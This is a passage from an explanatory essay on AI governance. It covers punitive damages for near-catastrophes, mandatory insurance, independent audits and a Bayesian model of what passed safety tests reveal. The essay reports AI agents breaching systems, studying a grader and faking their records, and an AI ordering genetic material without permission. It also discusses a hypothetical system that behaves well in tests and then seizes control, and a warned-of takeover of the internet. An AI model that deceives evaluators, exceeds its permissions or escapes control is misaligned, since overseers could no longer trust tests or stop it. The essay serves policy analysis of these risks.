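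Under Gabriel Weil's proposal, a company that nearly caused a catastrophe would pay extra, or punitive, damages for the larger danger it created. The proposal targets uninsurable disasters, which would cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

Suppose an AI system in a laboratory orders dangerous genetic material without permission, and the laboratory spends $2 million repairing the damage. The court finds that one in 100,000 such failures would start an epidemic like the earlier example and cause $30 trillion in losses. A developer worth $1 trillion would leave $29 trillion of that unpaid. Spread over 100,000 failures, the unpaid amount is $290 million per failure, so the developer would owe $2 million for the damage and $290 million for the risk.

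A developer that expected such bills would have a reason to prevent the small failure, which might also prevent the large one. The weak point is the estimate of one in 100,000, because if the jury preferred an expert who said one in 1,000, the punitive damages would rise to $29 billion. Even the smaller award might be unlawful in the United States, where the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional.

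The Hugging Face breach in July would be a difficult case for such a court. The agents did limited damage, and the parties would dispute how easily they could have done much more. Dario Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the internet by hijacking computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Someone who thinks the breach was a lapse in ordinary computer security would give the jury a far lower estimate.

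Governments could also require developers to buy insurance before they train or release powerful systems. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to inspect a developer's security, and it can charge a careless company more, as it would a factory without sprinklers. But insurers set prices using past claims, and there are few for AI disasters. Any policy would also have a limit, and the insurer, like a company's owners, would have no financial reason to care about losses above it.

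### Audits

An auditor can act before anyone suffers a loss. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst AI incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and study their training data. OpenAI voluntarily gave outsiders access after July, but a company with more to hide could refuse. A law could remove that choice. Illinois, for example, will require audits from 2028.

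That may be too late for the danger Amodei describes, since his 12 months end in September 2027. Audits are also of limited use if nobody checks whether the problems they find are fixed. After the trial review, OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes when they published their findings.

### What a passed test can show

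Auditors and developers both depend on tests, and Bostrom's paper on timing includes a simple model of them. In it, a system with probability *r* of causing a catastrophe when launched fails each test with probability *r* and passes with probability 1 − *r*. Safety work gradually lowers *r*, and a new test takes place each time *r* has fallen by another fifth. The arithmetic is easier to follow if *r* stays fixed.

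A system with a 10 per cent risk of failing each test has a 73 per cent chance of passing three in a row (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and one with a 20 per cent risk has a 51 per cent chance. Suppose a developer starts out thinking its system is equally likely to be either. After three passes, the chance that it has the riskier one is 0.51 ÷ (0.51 + 0.73), or about 41 per cent. The developer's overall estimate of the risk has fallen only from 15 to 14 per cent.

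More tests would help, but slowly. A system would have to pass 20 in a row before it was ten times as likely to be the safer one as the riskier one, and even the safer system would pass all 20 only about one time in eight.

Tests are much better at exposing terrible systems than at exposing less risky ones. Bostrom considers seven possible levels of risk and starts by treating each as equally likely, at about 14 per cent. The table shows how three passes would change those probabilities if *r* stayed fixed.

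| Risk of catastrophe | Chance of passing three tests | Probability of this risk level after three passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 39% |
| 5% | 86% | 35% |
| 20% | 51% | 21% |
| 50% | 13% | 5% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 0.01% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 0.0001% | Almost zero |

The average risk falls sharply, from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent, but a 9 per cent risk of killing 8.3 billion people still means about 750 million expected deaths. By the break-even figures for a one-year delay, another year of safety work would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one more percentage point.

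Bostrom concludes that a developer that can run tests should plan how to respond to the results instead of fixing a launch date in advance. It should launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing, and keep working if it fails. He adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on them. OpenAI acted on test results at least once, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

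The model assumes that a system is as likely to fail a test as to cause a catastrophe after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument gives a reason to doubt this. A system might recognise every test and behave perfectly in it, yet have an even chance of seizing control once nobody can stop it. It would pass three tests or 3,000, and the developer would learn nothing about the danger. The agents in July were much less skilful, since they misjudged how OpenAI would grade them. But they studied the grader and practised faking their records, so developers have good reason to wonder whether a stronger system would behave the same way outside a test as in one.
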